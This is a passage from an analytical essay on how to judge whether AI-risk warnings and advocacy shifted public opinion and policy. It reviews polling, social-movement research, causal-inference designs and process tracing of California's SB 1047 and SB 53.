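Few polls are suitable. Online polls often finish in three days, and Politico's began five days after the resignation. Academic surveys run for weeks, so an analyst should look for one that was running on 8 September and included a question about AI. Even a perfect survey would show only a short-term effect, which might have disappeared by October.

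### The distraction claim

Critics such as Lennard and Deborah Raji argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI. The researchers assigned participants to these groups at random, so later differences between the groups were effects of the headlines.

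The extinction headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms, so worrying about one AI danger apparently doesn't make the public worry less about another. In every group, people worried much more about present harms than about extinction.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments were large enough to rule out a big distraction effect but not a small one. Dividing each experiment into three equal groups would put about 1,200 people in each. With groups of that size, researchers can reliably detect a drop in concern from 50% to about 44%, but could easily miss a drop to 48%.

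The experiments also don't settle the critics' main complaint, which is largely about distracting lawmakers. Survey respondents can say they are very concerned about every danger, but a Senate committee has a limited number of hearing days, so hearings on extinction leave less time for discrimination. To test for this, an analyst would count hearings on each subject before and after the warnings, and check whether the total grew or one subject displaced another.

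### What a message can do

The Hoes and Gilardi experiments are also the best evidence that extinction warnings can change minds. But the researchers showed participants the headlines and questioned them soon afterwards. Outside an experiment, most people never see a given open letter, and those who do may see a rebuttal next to it.

The effects of political messages often fade quickly. In 2006 Alan Gerber and colleagues persuaded the campaign of Rick Perry, then governor of Texas, to let them randomise when and where its television advertisements ran. The advertisements clearly raised Perry's support, but most of the gain was gone about a week later. The effect of a single warning about AI may fade in the same way, while the effects of repeated warnings might build up. An experiment on AI warnings that questioned people again after a month would be much more informative than another that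 stopped after ten minutes.

Raising concern is also different from getting people to act. In a November 2025 test of messages about AI with 1,063 people, existential risk mobilised people least. People may feel they can do nothing about extinction, whereas they can easily picture a lost job or a child talking to a chatbot. The ranking needs some caution because of the sample size. If each person saw one of only two messages, the margin of error on the difference between them would be about six points, and it would be wider with more messages.

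A group that talks about jobs and children may recruit more supporters than one that warns of catastrophe, but those supporters will want laws on those issues. If its campaign succeeds, analysts shouldn't credit the result to warnings of catastrophe.

### Concern without priority

Many Americans who think AI could kill everyone do not consider it a top political issue. In Jain's survey of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% of all respondents named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of respondents thought extinction was likely but did not name AI.

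It follows that only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and named AI as a priority. People who expected extinction were hardly more likely than others to name AI (about 7% compared with about 5%). Rounding makes these figures approximate, but the gap would be much larger if people who believed in the danger usually demanded political action.

There are several possible reasons. Respondents may take "likely" to mean likely within a century. They may not believe that politicians can do anything about it. Or they may give the dramatic answer in a survey without believing it. In any case, a campaign that raises the 27% to 35% may not change what politicians hear from voters.

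The survey dates from May and June, so it cannot show whether AI became more important to voters in September. To find out, pollsters would have to ask the same kind of voters the same question about top issues. The question should list AI as one choice among many, since people who have just answered ten questions about AI will name it more often.

Concern about AI doesn't necessarily change votes, because voters can care about AI without knowing which party to support. In an NBC News poll from March 2026, which The Greek Courier (2026) reposted, 20% of voters said Republicans would handle AI better, 19% said Democrats, 33% said neither party was good at it, and 24% saw no difference. A month later, Fox News (2026) reported 51% for the Democrats and 46% for the Republicans. That leaves only 3% for any other answer, which gives the impression that voters had made up their minds, but most voters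 in the NBC poll favored neither party.

*Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that Republicans had a small lead on AI in a mid-September New York Times/Siena poll. Republicans lost both houses of Congress in November, so which party voters trusted on AI probably did not decide the election.

### Does opinion move policy?

In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro identified 357 clear shifts in American opinion between 1935 and 1979, then checked what happened to policy. Policy moved in the same direction as opinion in 43% of cases, moved in the opposite direction in 22%, and did not change in 33%. Policy and opinion moved together more often when the shift in opinion was large. This fits the idea that opinion influences policy, although an event such as a war can change both.

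Policy seems to follow public opinion more closely on salient issues. Paul Burstein's review *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003) concluded that opinion usually affects policy, and more so on issues people care about. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared 39 state policies with what a majority in each state wanted. The two matched only about half the time, but more often on prominent issues. Gilens and Page are more pessimistic about ordinary voters' influence, but they also studied whether policy follows people's preferences. On AI regulation, those preferences are already lopsided.

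In spring 2026, 75% of Americans told YouGov that the government should regulate AI more. In September, 86% told Quinnipiac that they supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Majority support has not been enough to make Congress act, so warnings that raised it from 75% to 80% would probably make little difference to policy.

People are much less certain about the specific decisions legislators face. When YouGov asked whether the federal government should block states from passing their own AI laws, 31% were in favour, 40% were against and 30% weren't sure. A senator who voted to block state AI laws would be unlikely to offend most voters.

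Warnings could therefore affect policy more by making AI a higher priority for voters, or by telling them what a particular bill would do, than by persuading more people that AI is dangerous. Polls rarely measure either effect. To find out whether a warning led to a law by changing public opinion, an analyst should check whether the share of voters who name AI as a top issue rose, and then whether legislators changed position after hearing from those voters.

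## How do researchers separate a movement's effect from everything else?

Laws have many causes besides campaigns, and Kolb, in *Protest and Opportunities*, considers this an important reason why movements' achievements are so hard to explain. Researchers mainly address this by comparing places, periods or cases where the amount of campaigning differed but little else did. Such comparisons are hard to find for AI risk advocacy, though easier to find for some other movements.

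### Gamson's two measures of success

William Gamson made the first systematic attempt in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975). He took a random sample of 53 American groups, many of them trade unions, that challenged the people in power between 1800 and 1945. Giugni (1994) explains in *The outcomes of social movements* that Gamson measured success in two ways. A group won acceptance if its opponents came to treat it as a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests. It won new advantages if the people it represented gained what it was asking for. A group could therefore win both, acceptance alone, new advantages alone, or neither.

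| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Full response (20 groups) | Co-optation (5 groups) |
| No acceptance | Pre-emption (6 groups) | Collapse (22 groups) |

Abigail Fuller gives the share that won most or all of the new advantages they sought as 49%.

Gamson's categories also apply to AI. Senators gave Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell a degree of acceptance by inviting them to testify in 2023. If people who warn about AI keep testifying but never get a law, Gamson would call that co-optation. He would call it pre-emption if a government passed a safety law while dismissing the same people as doomers.

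Neither measure shows that a group caused what it got. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) reports that Asian Americans, Latinos and American Indians benefited from the US Labor Department's affirmative action rules, although the organisations representing them had made little effort to win those benefits. White ethnic groups did make the effort and failed. Judging influence only by who gained would therefore credit organisations that had done little.

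Gamson found that groups did better if they had a single demand rather than several, were centralised, or used violence. In 1980 Jack Goldstone reanalysed the same data and found that organisation and tactics had no effect, and that groups mostly succeeded during national crises. Other researchers reanalysed the data with more advanced statistics and partly supported Gamson. The dispute continued because 53 groups are too few to settle it, and because a crisis can help a group to organise as well as to win.

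### How often movements have an effect

Amenta and colleagues reviewed 45 articles from five sociology journals, nearly all published between 2001 and 2009. The articles covered 54 movements or organisations, and in 50 cases the researchers found at least one positive effect on politics or policy. Amenta and colleagues classed the influence as strong in 18 cases, moderate in 20, weak in 12, absent in three and negative in one.

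That success rate of 93% is a poor guide to a typical campaign. More than half of the cases came from five of the most prominent American movements of the twentieth century, including labour, civil rights and feminism. Only 3 of the 24 analyses of the three most prominent movements found weak or no influence, while 13 of the 30 analyses of all the others found weak, no or negative influence. Bosi and Uba (2021), in *Collective Action Outcomes*, warn that researchers still don't choose movements at random and may therefore overestimate their impact. They also note that studies of movements miss the policy changes that happen without a movement.

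One positive result can easily arise by chance when a researcher tests many measures of a movement's activity. If the movement had no effect and the researcher tests ten unrelated measures at the usual 5% level, there is about a 22% chance that at least one will seem to have a positive effect.

Burstein (2019) set a stricter standard in *Testing Theories about Advocacy and Public Policy*. He collected every test of a theory about advocacy's effect on policy in 25 journals between 2000 and 2018, and checked whether the predictions came true. Most of the 19 theories predicted that advocacy would affect policy, and the theories' predictions fitted the data just over half the time. For a new movement of moderate size, like the one for AI safety, that rate is probably a better starting point than 93%.

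*The Consequences of Social Movements* (Bosi, Giugni and Uba, 2016) cites research which found that movements affect the agenda more than the adoption or implementation of policy. If AI risk advocacy follows this pattern, it should affect hearings and bills more than laws.

### The same tactic in different settings

In 47 of the 50 cases with a positive effect, the size of the effect depended on another factor, most often which party was in power. Amenta and colleagues explain this with the theory of political mediation, which holds that movements usually change policy through officials who expect to gain something by helping, such as votes, or to lose something by refusing. A tactic that works in one political setting may therefore fail in another.

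If the governing party and the civil service already sympathise with a movement, a small protest may be enough. If they don't, campaigners have to do something that threatens officials' jobs, such as supporting their opponents at the next election. Amenta and colleagues argue that legislators fear losing their seats much more than they fear protesters in their offices.

The Townsend Plan, a 1930s campaign for pensions of $200 a month, shows how recruiting supporters can conflict with influencing legislators. It quickly gained almost a million members in 1934, but its leaders could not present coherent testimony to Congress. The $200 figure attracted elderly supporters, but opponents then used it to turn the public against the more modest bills the organisation sponsored. The campaign's message hardly changed over the years, but its influence varied greatly. People who warn of extinction could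 face the same problem if the message that recruits volunteers makes a moderate bill sound extreme.

Mediation also makes an average effect misleading. Suppose a tactic raises a bill's chance of passing by 20 percentage points in 10 friendly states and has no effect in 40 hostile ones. The average effect is 4 points, which doesn't match the effect in any state.

The theory predicts that an open letter about AI will have more effect in a legislature whose majority already favours regulation than in one whose leaders oppose it. It also predicts that campaigners in the hostile legislature will achieve more through election spending than through another letter. If the letter had the same effect in both legislatures, that would count against the theory. As with policy windows, the analyst has to classify the legislatures before looking at the results.

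According to Amenta and colleagues, a national American movement with far-reaching goals needs a favourable party in power, an issue already on the agenda, strong organisation, credible claims, and a plausible plan to reward friends and punish opponents at elections. For most of 2025, campaigners for federal AI regulation lacked at least a favourable party in power.

### Public opinion and allies

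Public opinion is a serious rival explanation, because politicians may be responding to the same mood that produced the campaign. In a 2002 review of a decade of journal articles, Paul Burstein and April Linton argued that the direct effects of movements, parties and interest groups shrink once researchers take public opinion into account. These organisations affected policy in no more than about half of the tests they reviewed. Many of the studies had not measured public opinion, so it may explain some of the effects they reported.

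A campaign's estimated effect on a law may shrink when researchers adjust for public opinion. If opinion drove both the campaign and the law, the effect may never have existed. But if the campaign changed opinion, and opinion then changed the law, the adjustment removes part of what the campaign achieved. Researchers need to know whether opinion changed before or after the campaign.

Marco Giugni tested three accounts of how protest changes policy, using yearly figures from 1975 to 1995 on the ecology, antinuclear and peace movements in the United States, Italy and Switzerland. In the direct-effect account, protest changes policy by itself. In the indirect-effect account, protest first wins over the public or politicians, who then change policy. In the joint-effect account, protest changes policy when public opinion is favourable or the movement has powerful allies.

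In *The Policy Impact of Social Movements*, Giugni and Yamasaki (2009) summarise results in which the joint-effect account did best and the indirect account worst. Giugni could test the full combination of protest, allies and favourable opinion in six cases, and found an effect in three: the ecology movement in the United States and Switzerland and, less clearly, the American antinuclear movement. This is discouraging for campaigners who plan to raise public concern first and wait for politicians to follow. With AI, it would make more sense to time warnings for periods when allies hold power and the public is already worried.

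The movements' influence also followed a consistent order, with the ecology movement having the most and the peace movement having none that Giugni could detect. Giugni and Yamasaki had expected this because they think movements do better on issues of low salience, meaning those further from the state's core interests, where governments have more freedom to give way. Defence is closer to those interests than most environmental rules are.

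Giugni and Yamasaki then divided the same years into 30 periods of high or low protest and analysed them with a different method. The table uses their published data for each period to show how often policy changed within two years, or within five for nuclear energy.

| Movement | Policy changed after high protest | Policy changed after low protest |
|---|---|---|
| Ecology | 3 of 4 periods | 0 of 5 periods |
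| Antinuclear | 1 of 4 periods | 1 of 4 periods |
| Peace | 1 of 6 periods | 5 of 7 periods |
| All three | 5 of 14 periods | 6 of 16 periods |

Across all three movements combined, policy changed about as often after low protest as after high, which hides the ecology movement's apparent success. For the peace movement, policy changed less often after high protest, perhaps because people protest most when governments are arming and least willing to stop. These comparisons rest on very few cases, though. The ecology result would arise by chance about one time in 20, so one such result among three movements isn't very surprising.

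AI policy resembles defence more than river pollution because officials see advanced AI as a matter of military strength and competition with China. On this reasoning, campaigners should find it hard to influence. Three movements cannot prove the rule, since peace and ecology campaigns differ in many other ways. The rule also seems to conflict with the finding that policy follows public opinion more closely on prominent issues, though both can be true if politicians listen to voters on prominent issues and to campaigners on obscure ones.

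### Four ways to compare

The simplest design is to follow one place over time and check whether policy changes after campaigning increases. Lead-lag tests are one version of this. The main weakness of all such designs is that another cause of policy change may arise at the same time as the campaign. Giugni's study also had only 21 yearly observations for each country, which is few for estimating the separate and combined effects of protest, allies and opinion.

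Researchers can separate a campaign's effect from that of national events by comparing changes in places with and without the campaign. If support for a bill rises by 12 points in states with a campaign and by 5 in states without one, they attribute the 7-point difference to the campaign. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels anything that affects both groups equally. It assumes that without the campaign, support would have risen by the same amount in both groups. If support was already rising faster in the states with a campaign, the estimate will be too high.

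Synthetic control is useful when only one place had the campaign or law. The researcher compares that place with a weighted average of other places, choosing the weights so that the two match closely in the years beforehand. Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller used this method to study the tobacco tax that California's voters approved in 1988. Their synthetic California was about a third Utah, with smaller shares of Nevada, Montana, Colorado and Connecticut. By 2000, annual cigarette sales were about 26 packs per person lower in the real California than in the synthetic one. When the researchers repeated the analysis for 38 states without such a law, none showed as unusual a gap.

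The method assumes that the mixture of states would have kept matching the state being studied if there had been no campaign, and that the campaign did not affect the states in the mixture. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI. California is home to most leading AI companies, so no mixture of other states resembles it, and legislators elsewhere copy its bills.

Qualitative comparative analysis, which Giugni and Yamasaki used for their 30 periods, is designed for causes that work only in combination. The researcher records each condition as yes or no, then lists which combinations were followed by the outcome. Suppose states with a campaign and a sympathetic governor pass an AI safety law whether or not they have had a recent AI incident. The researcher can then drop the incident and treat the campaign and the governor together as sufficient.

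This assumes that the list includes every important condition and that the cut-offs between yes and no are sensible. Giugni and Yamasaki warn that the results are extremely sensitive to individual cases, so moving one state across a cut-off can change the conclusion. Each added condition also doubles the number of possible combinations. Three conditions give 8, but seven give 128, far more than the 50 states could fill.

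### Rain on the Tea Party rallies

In the designs above, researchers must account for why some places had more campaigning than others. A natural experiment avoids this problem if chance determined where there was more campaigning. The best-known example involving protest is a study of the Tea Party, a conservative movement that opposed the Obama administration's spending. On 15 April 2009, the tax filing deadline, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended its rallies across the United States. Large rallies probably took place where conservatives were already strong, so a link between rally size and later Republican votes would be weak evidence that the rallies increased those votes.

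Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, used rainfall instead. They compared 588 counties that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain on the day of the protests with 2,170 that did not. They adjusted for each county's usual chance of rain in April, so that they compared places with similar climates. They also adjusted for population, income, race, unemployment and past election results. Rain reduced the share of residents who attended by 0.082 percentage points, about half the average of 0.16%.

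The Tea Party movement grew stronger where the weather was dry for its first rallies. Those counties later had about 13% more local organisers, relative to the average, and gave about 14% more to a Tea Party fund in 2010. Their 2010 rallies also drew many more people. Newspapers in dry areas published about one more article on the Tea Party in the week of the first rallies. Members of Congress whose districts had dry rallies later voted more conservatively, and Democratic members there were more likely to retire.

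Each extra protester per thousand residents raised the Republican share of the vote in the 2010 House elections by 1.9 percentage points. Madestam and colleagues got this figure by essentially dividing rain's effect on votes by its effect on attendance. Working backwards from their estimates implies that rain lowered the Republican vote share by about 1.56 points and the share of residents who protested by 0.082 points. Dividing the first by the second gives 19 points for each 1% of residents who protested, or 1.9 for each extra protester per thousand.

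That division works only if rain affected votes through attendance alone. Madestam and colleagues accept that it might not have. Rain could also have made the rallies less inspiring for those who attended, or made journalists less likely to cover them. In either case the rallies would still have mattered, but the estimated effect of each extra protester would be wrong.

The statistician Andrew Gelman made a more basic objection in a blog post, *When do protests affect policy?* (2017). Rain falls in large weather systems, so neighbouring counties tend to get rain at the same time. Gelman suggested that the study had the equivalent of 5 or 10 independent observations, not 2,758. With 10, the margin of error would be roughly 17 times wider than if all 2,758 counties were independent. A reader of the blog replied with data from weather stations in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. For stations 50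 to 150 kilometres apart, the correlation between rainy days in April was 0.52, so nearby places are only partly independent.

Madestam and colleagues partly addressed this problem. They did not treat every county as independent, and they repeated the analysis with rainfall from other dates between 1980 and 2008, when there were no Tea Party rallies. None of those dates produced a combined effect as large as the one from the day of the rallies. Storms covered many counties on those dates too, so this comparison accounts for the clustering of rain better than an ordinary margin of error does.

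We can be less certain that the wet and dry counties were alike. After adjustment, their Republican vote shares in 2008 differed by about 1 point, with a margin of error of about 2.6. The true difference could be zero, but it could also be larger than the 1.56 points by which rain supposedly reduced the Republican vote share in 2010. Madestam and colleagues adjusted for the 2008 results, so the only concern is that the two groups may already have been changing at different rates.

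Gelman also thought protests probably do influence politics, by turning potential supporters into activists, and Madestam and colleagues reached a similar view. But the Madestam study measures only the effect of a bigger local rally. If the Tea Party as a whole had moved every county 3 points towards the Republicans, wet and dry counties would have moved equally, and comparing them would not have detected the shift.

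### Protests of the 1960s

Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) examined Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Wasow compared counties near protests with counties further away, and tracked newspaper coverage, speeches in Congress and opinion polls. After nonviolent protests, especially those that police or vigilantes attacked, newspapers, members of Congress and the public focused more on civil rights. When protesters used violence, attention turned to crime and disorder.

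The Democratic share of the presidential vote was also 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points higher in counties near nonviolent protests. Those counties may have differed in other ways, so Wasow used a natural experiment from April 1968 to study the effect of violence. Riots broke out in more than 100 cities after Martin Luther King's assassination, but fewer people rioted where it was raining. William Collins and Robert Margo had already used that month's rain to study how the riots affected Black Americans' incomes and property.

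Wasow estimated that the violent protests moved 1.5 to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans. Richard Nixon won that November by less than one percentage point of the popular vote, and Wasow concluded that Hubert Humphrey would probably have won without the violent protests. The top of Wasow's range is more than five times the bottom, so the study is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

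Gelman's objection about storms applies here too, since all the useful rain fell within a short period. In *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, Jonathan Mellon also reviewed 289 studies that used the weather in this way or examined its effects, and found that researchers had linked it to 194 different variables. Any of these could connect rain to votes without a protest. In April 1968, for example, rain might have delayed planting, reduced farm incomes and so changed how rural counties voted. Wasow's result holds only if routes like this were unimportant.

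Violence may also have different effects elsewhere. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands studied referendums before and after the 1992 Los Angeles riot and found that local voters became more willing to spend on public schools. This need not contradict Wasow, who studied a national election rather than a local question in a liberal city. The theory of political mediation predicts that results will vary between such settings.

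### What AI advocacy permits

Researchers cannot use rain to study an open letter that people sign online. They might use it to study street protests against AI companies, but these have been small, and rain that keeps 50 people at home will not measurably change votes.

Competition for news coverage is a more promising source of random variation. Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg studied about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002 and found that the US government was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with the Olympic Games or other big news. A researcher could likewise compare AI warnings that came out on busy and quiet news days. But there have been only a handful of major AI warnings since 2023, far fewer than the thousands of disasters in that study.

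American states offer more cases to compare. Their legislatures consider different AI bills on different timetables, and campaign groups are much more active in some states than in others. Researchers could compare outcomes short of passage, such as how many legislators support a bill or whether it clears a committee.

The national warnings are much harder to study this way. The pause letter reached all 50 states on the same day, as did the resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, so there is no unexposed group of states to compare against. Comparing states can show what local campaigning added, but any effect the warnings had everywhere cancels out. Any states that paid more attention to the warnings were probably those where people already cared about AI, so comparing them with other states wouldn't isolate the warnings' effect either.

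Comparing countries has the same problem, because the warnings were international. Britain, the European Union and the United States also differed in so many ways before 2023 that it would be hard to attribute their later policies to how seriously each took the warnings.

### How choosing friendly states inflates an estimate

Campaigners have limited money and spend it where they expect to win, which makes their campaigns look more effective than they are. The invented figures below show the share of legislators who support an AI safety bill in two groups of ten states. The campaign began in 2024, just after that year's count.

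| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten states with a campaign | 18% | 30% | 48% |
| Ten states without a campaign | 14% | 20% | 28% |

Suppose support rose by 18 points in the states where a group campaigned and by 8 points in the other states. To remove the influence of national news, an analyst would subtract the 8 points and credit the campaign with 10 rather than the full 18.

The 10-point estimate is still too high, because support was already growing faster in the states the campaigners chose. Between 2022 and 2024, before anyone campaigned, it rose by 12 points in those states and by 6 in the second group. If that difference had continued, it would account for 6 of the 10 points and leave 4 for the campaign. In that case, the ordinary before-and-after comparison made the effect look two and a half times as large as it was.

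Counting support in earlier years is therefore essential, but it doesn't always reveal the problem. Campaigners may choose a state because its governor has just promised to sign a bill. Support would have jumped after 2024 even without them, and nothing in the 2022 figures would show it. The opposite bias arises if campaigners rush to states where a safety law is in danger. Support may fall despite their work, and the campaign will look useless or harmful.

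The comparison with the other states may also be flawed. If their legislators read about the campaign and joined in, the campaign caused part of their 8-point rise, and subtracting all 8 points makes the estimate of its effect too low. The national warnings may have contributed to the rise in both groups, but researchers can't tell from these figures by how much.

A campaign group could avoid the selection problem by listing 20 promising states and randomly choosing the 10 where it will work. Researchers can also randomly assign briefings to individual legislators. With only 20 states, though, a real effect could be hard to distinguish from chance. If changes in support typically differ between states by about 8 points, the margin of error on a comparison of 10 states with 10 others is about 7 points, too large to reliably detect an effect of 4 points. Few campaigners would agree to stay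 out of half of their best states for such an uncertain answer. A national warning can't be randomly assigned to states, so researchers have to rely more on process tracing, which means looking for evidence of each step between the warning and a particular decision.

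## How can a particular law be traced back to advocacy?

Process tracing needs only one case, so analysts can use it when there is no suitable comparison. In California, process tracing gives fairly strong evidence that groups worried about AI catastrophe helped shape two bills, one of which became law. There is less evidence that their public warnings mattered, as distinct from their work with legislators.

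### Writing out the chain

A claim that advocacy led to a law has to be specific enough to be proved wrong. Befani's *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating* (2020) recommends replacing statements like "organisation X influenced the policy" with ones that name the document, who used it and which section of the policy it affected. For example, "Warnings changed Californian law" is too vague to test. A better claim is that the open letters of 2023 helped persuade state senator Scott Wiener to write SB 1047, and that this failed bill led to SB 53, which passed.

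The analyst then divides the claim into links and asks what evidence, or trace, each link should have left and what else could have produced the same result.

| Claimed link | Trace it should have left | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The letters made Wiener want a law | Speeches or official papers on the bill cite them | ChatGPT had already alarmed him |
| Campaigners shaped the text of SB 1047 | Drafts or emails show their proposals going into the bill | Wiener's staff copied President Biden's executive order |
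| SB 1047 led the governor to seek expert advice | The governor connects the two, and the dates fit | He would have sought advice anyway |
| SB 53 kept parts of SB 1047 | The texts share provisions that nobody else was proposing | Both texts copied what AI companies already did |

The story is true only if all four of these links are true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, there would be a 41% chance that all four were. A story can therefore be plausible at every step and still probably be wrong.

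### Four tests

Some traces are much more informative than others. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts them by two questions. Does the trace have to be there if the claim is true? And is finding it enough to confirm the claim? The answers give four tests:

- A straw-in-the-wind test is one where both answers are no. If a senator's diary shows a meeting with campaigners, their influence becomes slightly more likely, but senators meet many people.
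- A hoop test is one that a true claim has to pass. If campaigners made their proposal only after the bill's text was final, they can't have shaped it. Passing this test proves little, because many other people made proposals in time.
- A smoking-gun test confirms the claim if the trace turns up, as when police find a suspect holding a gun that has just been fired. An unusual passage from a campaign's draft that reappears in the bill would be a trace of this kind. Its absence does little harm to the claim, since legislative staff often rewrite what they are given.
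- A doubly decisive test is one where both answers are yes. A complete set of drafts and emails might show who wrote each clause and why legislators accepted it. BetterEvaluation, a website for evaluators, notes that such evidence is rarely available.

Collier warns against applying these categories rigidly, because the same piece of evidence can be a smoking gun or a straw in the wind, depending on what else the analyst knows.

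### A worked example

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a campaign influenced the text of a bill, and compares the bill with the campaign's earlier draft. A close match in wording is 40% likely if the campaign influenced the text and 5% likely if it didn't.

In 1,000 cases like this, the campaign would have mattered in 300, and 120 of those would produce a match. Of the 700 cases in which it didn't matter, 35 would produce a match. Finding a match therefore raises the probability that the campaign mattered from 30% to 77% (120 of 155 cases), and finding no match lowers it to 21% (180 of 845).

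This calculation uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The table applies it to an example of each test. The hoop-test probabilities come from Befani, and the others are illustrative.

| Test | Trace | Chance of the trace if the campaign mattered | Chance if it didn't | Belief if found | Belief if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The senator met the campaigners | 60% | 40% | 39% | 22% |
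| Hoop | The bill broadly resembles their proposals | 95% | 50% | 45% | 4% |
| Smoking gun | The wording matches their draft | 40% | 5% | 77% | 21% |
| Doubly decisive | A full drafting record credits them | 95% | 5% | 89% | 2% |

If the chance of an innocent match were 15% instead of 5%, finding a match would raise the probability only to 53%. Innocent matches happen when a bill and a campaign draft both copy a third document, or when the campaign copies the legislator. The World Bank's *Process Tracing Method in Program Evaluation* therefore treats matching wording as strong evidence only if the organisation's version came first and nobody else had proposed anything similar.

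Evaluators disagree about whether to use numbers. *Process Tracing Innovations in Practice*, which compares three versions of the method in development projects, favours the tests and a written scoring guide over formal Bayesian calculation. The World Bank guide advises evaluators to leave the figures out of most final reports. Befani defends numbers, or at least ranges, because a critic can then challenge a particular estimate. Befani's argument seems stronger while the evaluation is under way, as long as everyone treats a figure like 77% as an estimate rather than a measurement.

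### Who wrote SB 1047?

Wiener published an outline called SB 294 in September 2023 and introduced SB 1047 the following February. The final version of SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would have required developers to set up safeguards before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

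Both open letters came out before Wiener's outline, so they could have influenced him. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis that legislative staff prepared for senators that April, reproduces much of the pause letter and the whole extinction statement to explain why regulation was urgent. So the warnings reached the legislature and gave the bill's supporters an argument. But they may not have led to the bill, since staff wrote the analysis after he had introduced the bill, and they look for supporting material on any bill.

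The same document contains evidence of an older influence. In 2018 the legislature endorsed the Asilomar Principles, which AI researchers and other scholars had drawn up the year before at a conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, later the publisher of the pause letter. One of the principles is that AI's risks may be catastrophic or existential. So Californian legislators had formally accepted that idea five years before the letters, though the endorsement put no duties on anyone.

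The connection between campaigners and the text is easier to establish. In California, a bill's official sponsors are often outside organisations that help to write and promote it. The sponsors of SB 1047 were Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the group that organised the extinction statement.

Supporters and opponents of the bill agree that these sponsors influenced its contents. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill, credits them with many of its specifics. Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, a hostile account, says the Center for AI Safety drafted it "in all but name". This agreement is some evidence of the sponsors' influence, but both writers had a reason to make them look important, since one wanted to praise them and the other wanted to portray Wiener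 as their instrument.

Wiener seems to have become interested before the lobbying began. Pirate Wires quotes the center's senior policy counsel as saying that the center created its lobbying arm after inquiries from policymakers, including Wiener. Astral Codex Ten repeats a *New York Times* report that he got the idea at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco in 2023, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology's future. Those conversations may count as advocacy, but they were not public warnings. The letters may have influenced the discussions, although people in San Francisco had been talking about AI catastrophe for years.

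The contents of SB 1047 could plausibly have come from President Biden's executive order of October 2023 rather than from advocacy. According to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, Wiener said that the bill drew heavily on the order. Both use the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If that number also appeared in a campaign's draft, it would not be evidence that the campaign influenced the bill, because the campaign and the bill's drafters could each have copied it from the order.

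But the order can't explain the bill's basic design. Senator Scott Wiener had published his outline a month earlier, and his office described it at the time as a plan for safety testing, disclosure to the state, liability for foreseeable harm and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The order probably supplied details for a bill that Wiener already wanted. Federal inaction also motivated him. Fortune (2024) reported his argument that California had repeatedly had to act where Congress had not.

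### The veto and the expert group

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Google, Meta, OpenAI and several trade associations had campaigned against it, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). An analyst can trace their influence in the same way.

Newsom's veto message resembles the critics' arguments in two ways. In the spring, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had complained that small models could be more dangerous than the large ones the bill covered, and Newsom made the same point. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes the second resemblance. In August, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other Californian members of Congress had written to Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of mass-casualty harm from advanced models. Newsom's message then called for rules based on "empirical evidence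 and science".

Both objections came before the veto, so the claim that critics influenced Newsom passes a hoop test. It fails a smoking-gun test because the similarity is in the ideas, which many people had expressed. Anyone who accepts such similarity as proof of the advocates' influence has to accept it for their opponents too.

Newsom rejected the bill but accepted its main premise. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and that developers must adopt safety protocols. He then convened a group of experts to advise on frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group, which published its final report in June 2025.

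Without SB 1047 there would have been no veto, and Newsom probably wouldn't have convened this group that month. He might have done so later, since he had already told state agencies in September 2023 to study AI threats to critical infrastructure. At the least, the failed bill probably led to the expert advice sooner.

Legislators followed some of the experts' recommendations in SB 53, but the expert group existed because of a bill the advocates had sponsored. The experts' influence is therefore partly a result of the campaign, and an analyst who treated the two as competing explanations would give the campaign too little credit. In a note added in 2019, Collier cites work by Sherry Zaks showing that rival explanations do not always exclude one another.

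### What survived in SB 53

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. The legislature passed it by votes of 59–7 and 29–8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September. The table compares SB 53 with its predecessor. The middle column includes changes that a committee made in July, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes.

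| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
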